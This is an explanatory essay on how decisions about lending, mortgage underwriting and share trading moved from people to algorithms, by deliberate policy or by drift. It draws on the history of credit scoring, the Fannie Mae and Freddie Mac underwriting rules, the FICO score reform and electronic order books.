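# How consequential decisions moved to algorithms without an explicit decision to delegate

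## What it means for a decision to move to an algorithm

A decision algorithm is a fixed or learned procedure, usually in software, whose output determines or strongly influences a decision about a person, a price or a piece of content. Over roughly forty years, such procedures have taken over much of the work of deciding who gets a loan, what a share or a flat costs, what people read and whom a welfare agency accuses of fraud. Some of this shift followed from signed policies, but some may have come about through software purchases, budget cuts and habits that nobody at the time thought of as handing over control.

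The proportion of each kind matters for AI governance, because many plans assume that people will keep the final say over far more capable systems. It is also relevant to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental adoption of AI, without any sudden takeover. The phrase "the decision moved to an algorithm" is imprecise, as the example of an ordinary loan shows.

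### The parts of a loan decision

Suppose a woman asks her bank for $8,000 to replace a car. Fifty years ago, a loan officer would have interviewed her, checked her credit record and decided. Now she fills in a form and software returns an answer in seconds. The decision involves at least six separate acts: choosing the goal, gathering the facts, weighing them, setting the threshold (the score at which treatment changes, here from refusal to approval), approving or refusing the loan, and hearing any appeal.

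The loan officer could work with a vague goal, such as lending to people who pay back, but a scoring model needs an exact one. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, explains the procedure to its examiners in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007. Modelers take a sample of past accounts, sort them into "good" and "bad", and look for characteristics that separate the two. Banks define "bad" differently, but for ordinary customers it usually includes payments 90 days late and debts that the bank has written off. Some banks also use models that rank the same applicants by a different goal, the revenue they are expected to bring in over their first twelve months. People still choose the goal, but a few of them choose it once for all applicants.

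Credit-reporting agencies had already gathered most of the facts about a loan applicant before the applicant met the loan officer. The US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) counted more than 30,000 sources that supplied these agencies with data, generally every month. Loan officers and scoring models both use the resulting files, but an officer who reads a file has a chance of spotting a mistake in it, which a scoring model cannot do.

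The weighing changes more than one might expect. Loan officers often work with hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and an application that fails one hurdle may go no further. A scoring system gives points for each answer and adds them up, so that strength in one place can make up for weakness in another. The points come from a statistical analysis of past borrowers, typically a logistic regression, which has the form

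log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

where p is the probability that an account stays good, each x is a characteristic of the applicant and each b is its weight. A typical model has eight to fifteen characteristics.

Suppose the bank's old rule refused anyone whose debt payments exceeded 40% of income, and the woman with the car is at 43%. The loan officer turns her down. Now suppose the bank uses a scorecard instead. She gets only 15 points for her debts, but 70 for never having missed a payment and 40 for nine years in the same job. Her total is 125, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 110, so she gets the loan. The decision changed because the bank combined the facts differently, though nobody there changed their mind about her or about debt.

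The FDIC defines a cut-off score as the point below which a bank refuses credit and at or above which it grants it. Managers choose it by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses, and some banks have a person review a band of middling scores. The Federal Reserve found no universal threshold, since each lender picked its own to suit its business strategy. A bank can therefore automate every credit decision while its managers still control the cut-off, and they can adjust it more precisely than they could ever adjust the judgments of loan officers. In that respect, credit scoring moved power from officers to managers as well as from people to software.

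Even the question of who approves a loan has reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. The agency disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

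The CJEU did not accept that. According to the German court that referred the case, too low a score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a lender draws that strongly on a score, the CJEU held, producing the score is already an automated decision under EU data protection law. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not have the information. The ruling rests on the finding about refusals, so it does not make every score a decision. But it shows that one company can formally make a decision while another company's output determines the outcome.

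A person can still handle an appeal even if software has done everything else. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, an applicant whose assessment involved automated processing of personal data may ask the lender for a clear explanation, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her must tell her about this right. The directive works through national law and applies from 20 November 2026.

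### How far each part can move

Engineers have had ways to describe partial handovers for decades. The best known is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) turned the scale into a tool for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far.

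At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2, 3 and 4 it offers a full set of options, a short list, or a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person objects within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts without asking, and the levels differ only in how much it tells people afterwards. At level 10 it need not tell them anything. Four categories are enough for most purposes: the computer informs, recommends, acts unless vetoed, or acts alone.

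The step from level 5 to level 6 deserves more attention than its place in the middle of the scale suggests. The officer sees the same screen and the same two buttons at both levels, but if she presses neither, the loan goes out only at level 6.

Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can be automated to a different level. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that carries out an action its users have chosen at level 10, then offers one possible insight from the data at level 4. A bank may likewise fetch credit files at level 10 and approve loans at level 4. The four stages fit the middle of the loan decision fairly well, but none covers choosing the goal at the start or hearing an appeal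 at the end, and the threshold doesn't clearly belong to any of them.

An older complaint about the scale, made in an essay on the STS Roundtable site, is that a single line from manual to automatic can only represent cases in which more automation means less human control. The bank manager with her cut-off score is a counterexample, at least if the control in question is hers. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and they still do. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), uses a five-level scale derived from them, in which the user goes from operator to collaborator, consultant and approver as the agent takes over more of the work.

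The scale's bigger weakness for historical purposes is that it describes only how a system was designed to work. A system in which an officer must approve each loan is at level 5 whether she spends half an hour or four seconds on a file.

### Choosing to delegate, and drifting into it

An explicit decision to delegate is a recorded choice, by someone with the authority to make it, to have an algorithm rather than a person decide a stated class of cases. Drift occurs when many smaller choices change who or what decides, and nobody framed any of them as a choice about delegation.

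Drift often works through defaults, meaning what happens if nobody intervenes. A person can intervene with an override, which replaces an algorithm's output with a different decision. But people who can override an algorithm may not be free to do so, as US bank supervision shows. The FDIC tells examiners to expect "considerable caution" with overrides wherever a scoring system predicts losses well and reflects the bank's appetite for risk, and it equates a high volume of overrides with having no cut-off score at all. Ten years before the FDIC's text, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sent bank chief executives a bulletin on credit scoring that listed "excessive overrides" among the improper practices its examiners had found (OCC 1997).

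The supervisors argue, with good reason, that an override brings in information the model did not use, and that a bank that makes many overrides can no longer tell whether its model works. But the same argument means that the better a model performs, the harder it is for an officer to justify departing from it.

Final say is the power to stop, change or reverse a decision in practice, as distinct from the formal right to do so. Reversibility is how feasible it is to return a decision to people or change the algorithm that makes it, given the money, time and skill required and the legal constraints. Reversibility can be low even when everyone involved wants to go back, as with lock-in, where each user keeps a system because others use it.

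Three invented cases show what the definition of an explicit decision catches and what it lets through.

In the first case, a bank's credit committee signs a policy that from 1 March the scoring system will approve or refuse all personal loans under $10,000, with no review by an officer. This is an explicit decision to delegate because it is on record, the committee has the authority to make it, and the policy names both the loans covered and the system that will decide them.

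In the second, a software supplier ships an upgrade. Until now, each application waited until an officer clicked "approve". After 24 hours, the new version automatically approves any application that scores above 700, unless an officer has objected. The bank's IT manager installs it with the default settings. The maintenance log records the change only as a new version number, and the IT manager has authority over software but not over lending. The bank has moved from level 5 to level 6 by drift, because nobody with the power to decide on that move has done so.

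The second case would be harder if the head of lending had signed off the release notes and page 60 had described the new setting. By the definition, that would be an explicit decision even if she never read as far as page 60, because the test depends on the record rather than on what she was thinking. This is a drawback, but the alternative is to guess what people had in mind decades ago, which seems worse.

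The third case involves no new software. A bank sends applications with middling scores to 20 reviewers, who each handle 20 files a day, or one every 24 minutes in an eight-hour day. The bank then cuts the team to four. Each reviewer now has 100 files a day and less than five minutes for each, and most of them start agreeing with whatever the system recommends. They have no time to look for other evidence, so this can happen without automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The lending policy has not changed, and a person still signs every file. But the oversight has become nominal, meaning that someone formally approves decisions but lacks the time, information, authority or incentive to change them.

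In the third case, the director signed a budget and had the authority to do so. The budget was a decision about salaries, so the definition counts the case as drift. The director may have known what would happen to the reviews, in which case the definition misses a deliberate choice that left no record, and it will miss others like it. "No explicit decision" therefore has to mean that no record of one has been found. That is fairly strong evidence that nobody made one if an inquiry has gone through a public agency's papers, but much weaker evidence for a private company that publishes little about its internal workings.

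### Three questions for five fields

The five fields are consumer credit, stock trading, social media feeds, pricing and welfare enforcement. Each faces the same questions:

1. Who decided before?
2. Which recorded choices changed that?
3. What happened when someone tried to change it back?

The first question is who made the decision before the algorithm did. It is included partly to prevent nostalgia, since that person may have been applying a rule book or guessing, and in some fields no single person made the decision. It needs a separate answer for each part of the decision, because the person who gathered the facts often did not set the threshold. The second question is whether anyone explicitly decided to delegate. The third is what happened when somebody tried to reverse the system. This is the best available test of who has final say, because a formal right to reverse a system is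 weak evidence until somebody tries to use it. Where nobody has tried, it is unknown whether the system can be reversed, and the lack of attempts should not be taken as a sign that people are either content or trapped.

In all five fields, the decisions affect very large numbers of people, the change happened long enough ago to compare the periods before and after it, and there are documents to study. Relying on documented cases creates a selection problem. Several of these fields are well documented partly because something went wrong, leading to the lawsuits, inquiries and press investigations that produced the documents. An algorithm that took over routine decisions and made them well would have left far fewer records, as would one that its owner quietly switched off after a short period of poor results.

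This almost certainly makes the five cases look more harmful than automated decisions in general, and perhaps harder to reverse. Its effect on how common drift appears is less clear. Organisations that never thought a handover through may be more likely to end up in a scandal, which would make drift overrepresented in the sample. But investigators looking for someone to hold responsible will find signed policies that nobody would otherwise have seen, which makes drift appear less common. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger. Five histories chosen this way can show that a consequential decision can move to an algorithm without anyone choosing to move it, and by what steps, but not how often this happens.

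## How credit scores became a condition of lending

In the 1950s, a person decided whether an American could borrow money. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009), a sociologist's history of how credit scores entered mortgage lending, reports that traditional lenders acted as though applicants either deserved credit or did not. They judged each applicant individually, and their judgments were open to argument.

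In the late 1950s, a firm called Fair, Isaac & Company began selling finance companies scorecards to use instead of arguing over loan applications. The firm used a lender's past accounts to assign points to each answer on the application form, then printed the points on a card so that staff could add up an applicant's total by hand. *What Lenders See*, Poon's 2012 dissertation on the firm, dates the manufacture of these scorecards from 1957. The work was rather industrial, and Fair Isaac hired housewives to process the data.

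Managers could also make every clerk on the shop floor stricter or more lenient at the same time by changing the card's pass mark.

### How points become odds

The total on a scorecard stands for odds, meaning the number of borrowers who will repay for each one who will not. Designers can fix the scale by choosing how many points double the odds. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 points double them and that a score of 660 means 30 to 1. Then

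odds = 30 × 2^((score − 660) / 20)

At a score of 660, the odds are 30 to 1, meaning that 30 borrowers repay for every one who defaults. The odds halve to 15 to 1 at 640 and halve again to 7.5 to 1 at 620. The default rate is therefore one in 31, or 3.2%, at 660 and one in 8.5, or 11.8%, at 620. A 40-point drop in score multiplies the default rate by more than three and a half.

The points are rescaled weights from a logistic regression. On a scale where 20 points double the odds of repayment, one unit in the regression is worth 20 / 0.69, or about 29 points, because doubling the odds adds 0.69 to their natural logarithm. A spotless payment record with a weight of 1.4 would add about 40 points and roughly quadruple the odds, whatever else is on the form.

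The formula only ranks borrowers, and nothing in it makes 660 special. A borrower at 659 has an expected default rate of 3.3%, compared with 3.2% at 660.

Fair Isaac's early scorecards each belonged to one lender, but the FICO score, which the firm introduced in the late 1980s, was available to all lenders. According to Poon, Fair Isaac placed separate formulas at the three big competing US credit bureaus, and all three came to sell the results under one brand on a scale from 300 to 850. The formulas use only what the bureaus have on file, mainly debts and payment records. They leave out income and occupation because these would be too expensive for the bureaus to collect and keep up to date. Credit card companies and car lenders adopted the scores early, and mortgage lenders were among the last to do so.

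### A number that brokers could not edit

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote most of the rules for American mortgages. The federal government set up Fannie Mae in 1938, made it a government-sponsored company in 1968, and set up Freddie Mac in 1970. The two companies buy mortgages from lenders, which gives the lenders money for new loans, and turn many of those mortgages into securities for investors. They don't lend to home buyers themselves. A lender that wanted to sell to them had to follow their guidelines for underwriting, the work of judging whether a loan is an acceptable risk.

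In 1990, an underwriter with a thick rule book decided whether to approve a mortgage. Lenders interpreted the rules so differently that one lender's "A-" loan looked much like another's "B".

Underwriters got their facts from a merged credit report, which combined files from several bureaus with checks on the applicant's job and income. Mortgage brokers, who earned commission on completed loans, helped prepare it. Two former Fair Isaac specialists told Poon that brokers would "cleanse" a report, changing by hand whatever someone in the office said was wrong. Some of these changes must have been honest, since credit files do contain mistakes, but Freddie Mac had no easy way to tell which. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac responded by adding rules until, as one of the specialists recalled, anyone who followed them exactly would never have made a loan.

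Fair Isaac proposed a special mortgage score based on merged reports. The two companies would not buy loans underwritten with that score because they knew that people tampered with the reports.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were meanwhile looking for ways to automate underwriting. Fannie Mae put much of its effort into programs that imitated human underwriters, while Freddie Mac turned to statistics on which loans had defaulted. Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, said in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* that research in the early 1990s had shown the company how well general credit scores predicted mortgage performance. She also said that the old guidelines were poor at weighing a strength against a weakness, or at spotting when several small risks added up to a large one.

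That explains why Freddie Mac wanted credit history in statistical form, but not why it bought an existing score instead of building its own. It could have fitted its own formula to raw data sent electronically by the credit bureaus, which brokers could not have altered either. Poon found that even Fair Isaac, which had hoped to sell a score designed for mortgages, never learned the reason. The choice mattered a great deal because a FICO score was a separate number that any other company could buy, compare and use to set rules, whereas raw data would have been used only inside Freddie Mac's formula.

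### The letter of 11 July 1995

On that date Michael Stamper, Freddie Mac's head of risk management, wrote to the chief executives and credit officers of all the lenders that sold it loans. His letter is attached to *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's Key Role in Subprime Lending* (Pinto, 2008), testimony to Congress in which a former chief credit officer of Fannie Mae blamed the two companies for the financial crisis. That argument is much disputed, but the letter does not depend on it.

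Stamper sorted borrowers into three bands by FICO score. Above 660, the underwriter should do a basic review to confirm that the borrower was willing to repay. Between 620 and 660, the review should cover every aspect of the borrower's credit history. Below 620, the review should be particularly detailed, and the underwriter should treat the score as a strong sign that the borrower was not willing enough to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. Lenders could instead use a rival company's bankruptcy score, and Stamper gave equivalent bands for it. He wrote that no single score meant a person would default, and that underwriters were "still responsible" for judging the file as a whole.

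The letter illustrates this with a borrower named Kim. Her loan is acceptable because her score of 730 and excellent record make up for debts that would take 41% of her income, more than Freddie Mac recommended. But if her previous mortgage and car loan were missing from the credit report, and her credit union reported two payments 60 days late and a repossessed car, the loan would no longer qualify. Her score would still be 730, so an underwriter who looked only at the score would misjudge the loan.

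On its face, the letter left the decision with people and told them which applications to examine most closely. It also gave lenders a reason to be wary of low scores. Stamper announced that Freddie Mac would include more low-scoring loans in its quality checks, so a lender that approved someone with a score of 610 was more likely to have to defend the loan.

Poon writes that Fannie Mae adopted the same 660 line in October. Industry insiders told her that it had little choice, because lenders were sending it loans that Freddie Mac had already turned down. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* supports that explanation, reporting at the time that Fannie Mae had warned lenders not to sell it riskier loans than they sold to Freddie Mac. But the article gives the figure in Fannie Mae's letter as 620. Both figures may be right, since Fannie Mae's 1997 guidelines used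 the two lines together, much as Stamper had.

Fannie Mae promised not to use the new scores to second-guess loans it had already bought. It also told lenders they would soon have to send in borrowers' names and Social Security numbers so it could look up the scores itself. Lenders could ignore credit scores, but their biggest customers would be checking them anyway. The newspaper concluded that lenders had no "genuine alternatives".

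### How a soft minimum became a border

Freddie Mac had made its underwriting software, Loan Prospector, generally available in February 1995, five months before the letter. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter came out the same year. Loan Prospector weighed the FICO score along with factors such as the applicant's income and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, then returned "accept" or "caution". Freddie Mac told a Senate committee in 1996 that borrowers with scores below 620 were 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. Even so, it intended 660 as a soft minimum, and other strengths in an application could make up for a lower score. In *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*, written for the Federal Reserve that year, Avery, Bostic and colleagues likewise expected lenders to approve some people with bad scores and refuse some with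 good ones.

Lenders were slow to adopt the software. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) collects their complaints from trade journals of the time. A Loan Prospector approval cost around $400 in late 1995, and staff needed training. Neither company would accept the other's decision, so a lender that wanted to compare prices had to pay twice. In the first half of 1997, lenders ran less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system.

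A refinancing boom then brought a surge of applications, and lenders without the software had to find many extra underwriters quickly. By 2001 the two systems handled about 60% of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought. A manager could sign up just to clear the backlog, without a view on whether software assessed borrowers better than people did. The manager also could not inspect how the software reached its results. Freddie Mac had published its manual rules but kept Loan Prospector's formula secret, as SCHUFA later did with its scoring formula in Germany.

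During these years the industry began using 660 on its own to classify borrowers, although it had been part of a formula suggesting how carefully to review a loan file. Lenders that served people above 660 called themselves prime lenders, and those that developed loans for people below it became, by default, subprime lenders. Pinto quotes the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which in January 1997 described 660 as "the investment-grade score" and cited Freddie Mac's letter as the authority. In 2001 federal bank regulators included low FICO scores in a list of typical subprime characteristics, but warned that the list was only illustrative. By 2008 Pinto was counting every borrower below 660 as subprime, including ten million whose loans the industry had recorded as prime.

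Standard & Poor's did the most to spread the scores beyond Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It rated securities made from mortgages that those two would not buy, and it needed a way to compare loans that different lenders had judged with different software, so it offered to test the software. As Poon describes it, a developer sent in 10,000 to 15,000 randomly chosen loans plus 1,000 bad ones, and the agency checked the system's predictions against what had happened. The developer also had to promise by contract not to change the system without telling the agency. Because Standard & Poor's used FICO scores in its own tests, developers who left them out put themselves at a disadvantage. In 1998, 50% of prime and 30% of non-prime loan files included a credit score, and by 2003 virtually all did.

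Under the old rules, underwriters were supposed to refuse subprime loans. Scoring borrowers on a numerical scale let lenders treat these loans as ordinary products with a higher price, and some lenders eventually offered hundreds of price levels. Poon argues that this is how subprime lending grew from a niche into a mass market, using a tool that Freddie Mac had introduced to maintain its own standards. The sequence of events supports her argument, but she traces only one cause of the boom and does not try to measure how much it contributed.

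In 2000, after critics objected that nobody outside Fair Isaac could see how the FICO score worked, Fannie Mae reprogrammed its Desktop Underwriter software to assess borrowers from the underlying credit data instead. It still required lenders to submit FICO scores with every application. In Poon's reading, investors needed the scores to compare Fannie Mae's securities with those of other issuers.

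### Did the software loosen lending, or did the new rules?

Automation and new lending standards arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, in a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, separated them by comparing early users of two automated underwriting systems. The first version of Desktop Underwriter applied Fannie Mae's existing manual rules, while Loan Prospector applied new rules derived from default statistics. Because both groups had automated at the same time, any difference that developed between them should come from the rules.

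The evidence is mostly against the idea that adventurous lenders picked Loan Prospector because it was looser. The company a lender already did business with was the best predictor of its choice. Of the loans they sold to either Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the early Loan Prospector users had been selling about half to Freddie Mac, and the early Desktop Underwriter users about a quarter.

The new rules gave less weight to income. Underwriters working by hand normally wanted a borrower's debt payments to stay below 36% of income, though they had some discretion. Loan Prospector reportedly accepted ratios as high as 72% if the rest of the application was strong enough, because the ratio was only weakly linked to default statistically. After lenders adopted it, the share of their loans that exceeded two and a half times the borrower's income rose by about 18%, or about three percentage points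 from a base of roughly 15% of the market. The increase came from borrowers at all income levels.

House prices also grew by an extra 1.5 percentage points between 1993 and 1997 in counties where early Loan Prospector users had a market share 3.6 percentage points larger. Automation alone had no statistically significant effect on prices, and it shortened application handling by only about two days. Extrapolating to the whole country, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that the new standards account for 44% to 77% of the rise in US house prices from 1993 to 2002. That range is much less certain than the lending result because it depends on the assumptions that later adopters behaved like the first few and that a comparison between counties holds for the whole country.

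If the lending result is right, people at Freddie Mac, not computers, relaxed the standards, based on evidence about defaults. The software let them do this for many lenders at once, most of which could not see which rule had changed. Thousands of underwriters with rule books might have relaxed their standards to the same degree, but it is very unlikely that they would have done so at the same time.

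### One point either side of the line

Credit scores follow a smooth curve across the population, but *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman's 2011 examination of loan records, found that the number of mortgages jumps upward at scores of 620 and 660. More surprisingly, borrowers just above a cut-off defaulted more often than those just below it, despite having slightly better scores.

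Their explanation is that the cut-off determined which applications a person reviewed. Freddie Mac executives told them that programmers had coded cut-offs of 620 and 660 into the software. An applicant at 620 was noticeably more likely to get an "accept", which usually ended the review. An applicant at 619 was more likely to get a "refer" or "caution", after which an underwriter might ask about savings, odd sources of income or a recent job loss, and perhaps meet the applicant in person. The underwriter then rejected some of the bad risks.

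Bubb and Kaufman use a small model to show why a sensible lender would behave this way. Suppose that investigating an application costs 1% of the loan and catches a third of the people who would otherwise default, and that defaulters repay nothing. Investigating is worth the money only if more than 3% of applicants with that score would default, because a third of 3% is 1%. At scores just above this cutoff, the lender approves everyone, and about 3% default. At scores just below it, the lender investigates, turns away about one applicant in a hundred, and has a default rate of about 2%. The default rate therefore jumps at the cutoff even though the applicants on either side are almost equally risky.

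Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig had explained the jump differently. They proposed that loans above 620 were easier to sell to investors, so lenders, who would not bear the losses, stopped checking them properly. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the share of loans that lenders sold did not jump at either cut-off. Defenders of the resale explanation objected that this result came from mixing two separate markets, one for loans bound for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for all other loans. But 18% of the relevant loans from 2003 to 2007 had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, and the pattern persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut. Bubb and Kaufman's argument seems stronger. On either account, lenders checked applicants above the cut-off less carefully, and the lower default rate below it suggests that a person with time to read the file could find things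 the score had missed.

Some people at Freddie Mac suspected that the score's accuracy depended on this work. In an internal email of April 2004, which Pinto quotes, Donald Bisenius wrote that FICO might predict mortgage defaults so well partly because of "all the other processes traditionally required in mortgages", and warned that the relationship could change without them. Pinto's figures fit the warning. In 1992, borrowers with scores of 620 to 659 were seven times as likely to fall seriously behind within two years as those with scores of 720 to 759. By about 2004, they were twelve times as likely. But lenders changed much else in those years, including the size of the down payments they asked for.

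### Eight years to change the score

In 2023, lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software, or a scorecard from the Federal Housing Administration, to underwrite more than 80% of reported loans for buying a single-family home to live in, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. By then, lenders had for decades had to provide a score from one model, now known as Classic FICO, with every mortgage they sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, unless the borrower had no score.

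In 2018 Congress tried to open the mortgage market to alternatives to Classic FICO. It told the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to create a process for validating more advanced models. FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) reports that in July the agency dropped a review it had already begun so that it could carry out the law, and that it issued a rule establishing the process in August 2019. In October 2022 the agency approved FICO 10T and a competitor, VantageScore 4.0. Both models predict default more accurately than Classic FICO and can take account of rent payments. The agency planned to have lenders deliver both scores with each loan.

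The Federal Housing Finance Agency planned to require lenders to provide two new credit scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, with loans they sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the requirement never took effect. The agency consulted the industry, received nearly a thousand survey responses, and revised its timetable in February 2024. In January 2025 it dropped its late 2025 target without setting a new date. Six months later it decided to let lenders choose between Classic FICO, the existing score, and VantageScore 4.0. A limited group of lenders began using VantageScore 4.0 in April 2026, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac opened it to all approved lenders on 9 September 2026. At the start of October 2026, lenders still could not use FICO 10T for loans they sold to the two companies, and Classic FICO had no retirement date.

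Lenders may now choose the credit score model loan by loan, as long as they use the same one for every borrower on the loan. This tempts them to use whichever score is more favorable. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adjusted their upfront fees on 30 September to align the two scales, and Fannie Mae's lender letter (2026) requires the loan data to show which model the lender used.

It is hard to tell how widely lenders use VantageScore 4.0. *VantageScore 4.0 Adoption Reaches Top 30 Mortgage Originators* (National Mortgage Professional, 2026) repeats the developer's statement that the 30 largest mortgage lenders were using the model by June. *Questions Remain About VantageScore 4.0 Adoption* (Hollier, 2026) reported the same month that the lenders behind most conventional mortgages used VantageScore "in some fashion", and that it was unclear how they handled differences between the two scores. Both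 reports count lenders rather than loans, and a bank trying out a new score may still sell nearly all its mortgages using the old one.

The reform was about which company's credit score a lender could use, and the agency never planned in these eight years to give the judgment back to loan officers. Their remaining role is manual underwriting, and the software mostly determines when that happens. Freddie Mac's *Underwriting Reminders for Loan Product Advisor® Caution Risk Class Mortgages* (2023), which covers the current version of Loan Prospector, requires lenders to manually underwrite any loan the software marks "caution". The underwriter therefore starts with a file already labelled as probably too risky. The software can also accept borrowers without credit scores, and under Freddie Mac's *Mortgages for Borrowers Without Credit Scores* (2024) only the "caution" cases must go to a person.

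Freddie Mac's *Additional requirements for Borrowers with usable Credit Scores* (2016) required underwriters to use the FICO score even for manually underwritten loans, along with the codes that explain why the score was not higher. Underwriters had to work through the problems those codes pointed to before they could find the borrower's credit acceptable.

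## How stock trading came to run faster than people can act

In the US stock market, people decide in advance what a trading program may do and examine afterwards what it did, but they rarely judge a trade before it happens. Mortgage software still sends some applications to an underwriter, but stock trading has no equivalent step. In 1989, people still did most financial trading themselves, by telephone or face to face on a trading floor. While credit scores spread largely through letters, software contracts and habit, much of the change in share trading came through rules published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gave its reasons each time.

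### What the specialist decided

On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), every stock had a specialist, a trader who ran the market in it from a fixed post on the floor. *The Quixotic Quest for Fairness* (Traflet and Gruver, 2015) dates the job to 1871, when the exchange replaced daily auctions with continuous trading. The specialist kept the order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders. He matched buyers with sellers, decided who took part in a trade and in what order, and could trade with his own firm's money when no match existed. In return, the exchange required him to maintain a "fair and orderly market", which could mean buying at a loss when everyone else was selling.

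The privileges were valuable because only the specialist could see the whole book. *A Material Political Economy* (MacKenzie, 2016), a sociologist's history based on interviews with traders and programmers, describes another privilege. By 1990 a small firm in South Carolina, Automated Trading Desk (ATD), was sending computer-generated orders down a telephone line to terminals at the specialists' posts. The terminals could execute these orders at once, but a specialist could set his to wait until he pressed "enter", which let him delay a trade until it suited him. On the ten-level automation scale this was level 5, where the computer acts only if a person approves.

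Nasdaq, the other big US stock market, had no trading floor. Its market makers posted their quotes on screens and did much of their trading by telephone. These firms continually quoted a price at which they would buy a stock and a higher price at which they would sell it, and they earned the difference, called the spread. Share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. The market makers had an informal rule against quoting odd eighths, and anyone who broke it could expect an abusive phone call. The rule kept the typical spread at 25 cents.

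### An order book without a specialist

In an electronic order book, a sorting rule replaces the specialist's judgment about who trades first. The rule usually ranks orders by best price, then by earliest arrival. Suppose Ann bids $20.00 a share for 100 shares, Bob bids $20.00 for 400 a moment later, and Carol bids $19.99 for 500. An order arrives to sell 300 shares at $20.00 or better. The computer sells 100 to Ann and 200 to Bob, leaves Bob's bid for the other 200 in the book, and sells none to Carol. The rule always determines who trades first, but it doesn't require anyone to buy when the bids run out.

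Market makers can automate their side too. A simple program centers its two quotes on

c = v − kq

where v is its prediction of the stock's price, q is the number of shares it holds and k sets how strongly it tries to get back to holding none. Take an invented case in which v is $20.01, the program holds no shares, and it quotes one cent either side of c. It bids $20.00 and offers at $20.02. If it then buys 1,000 shares, and k is one cent per thousand shares, it cancels both quotes and replaces them with $19.99 and $20.01. The lower offer makes a sale more likely.

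ATD's first model predicted share prices 30 seconds ahead. It used the relative sizes of the best bid and best offer and the recent price trend, but its most useful input was the price of stock index futures in Chicago, which usually moved slightly before the shares did.

That lag is why speed matters. If futures drop and the program's prediction falls to $19.97, its bid of $19.99 is two cents too high, and any firm that notices first can sell to it at that price. High-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell in large volume and may hold a position for only milliseconds, hurry to cancel their own out-of-date quotes and to trade against everyone else's.

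### Four steps away from the floor

Automated trading on Nasdaq first became possible through a measure to protect small investors. During the crash of October 1987, many market makers stopped filling small orders that came in through Nasdaq's automatic system. The SEC then pressed Nasdaq's parent body to make market makers fill such orders at the prices on their screens. Traders whom the market makers called "bandits" soon learned to watch for quotes that were slow to change and to trade at those prices through the system. By the mid-1990s there were more than 2,000 of these traders.

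ATD's staff sat beside some of these traders, asked why they made each trade, and wrote a program that did the same thing faster. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, a rule barred market makers from automatically updating their quotes in response to other firms' quotes, because regulators feared they would use software to avoid their obligation to trade. So the outsiders automated before the market makers they traded against.

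The outsiders also needed somewhere to sell what they had bought. Island, an electronic venue that opened in 1995, let any user put orders directly into its order book, executed them automatically, and published a data feed from which a computer could rebuild the whole book. Many people traded there by keyboard, on the same terms as programs. Island attracted heavy trading at competitive prices without a specialist.

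Venues like Island worked as exchanges but were not legally treated as exchanges. In 1998, the SEC's Regulation ATS (for "alternative trading systems") let them either register as exchanges or remain brokers with extra duties. Once a venue handled 5% of the trading in a stock, it had to show its best orders in the public price feed. The SEC wanted markets to compete without leaving part of the trading out of public view. People could go on trading as before, but orders from fully automatic venues now appeared alongside the specialists' quotes, and the traditional exchanges had to compete with these venues.

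In *Where do electronic markets come from?*, Castelle, Millo and colleagues (2016) studied the debate that led to the regulation. They conclude that the debate blurred what counted as an exchange, and that the legal and technical basis for high-frequency trading emerged from it as an "unintended consequence". The regulators were arguing about competition and fairness, so the shift to high-frequency trading looks like drift, even though every document was public.

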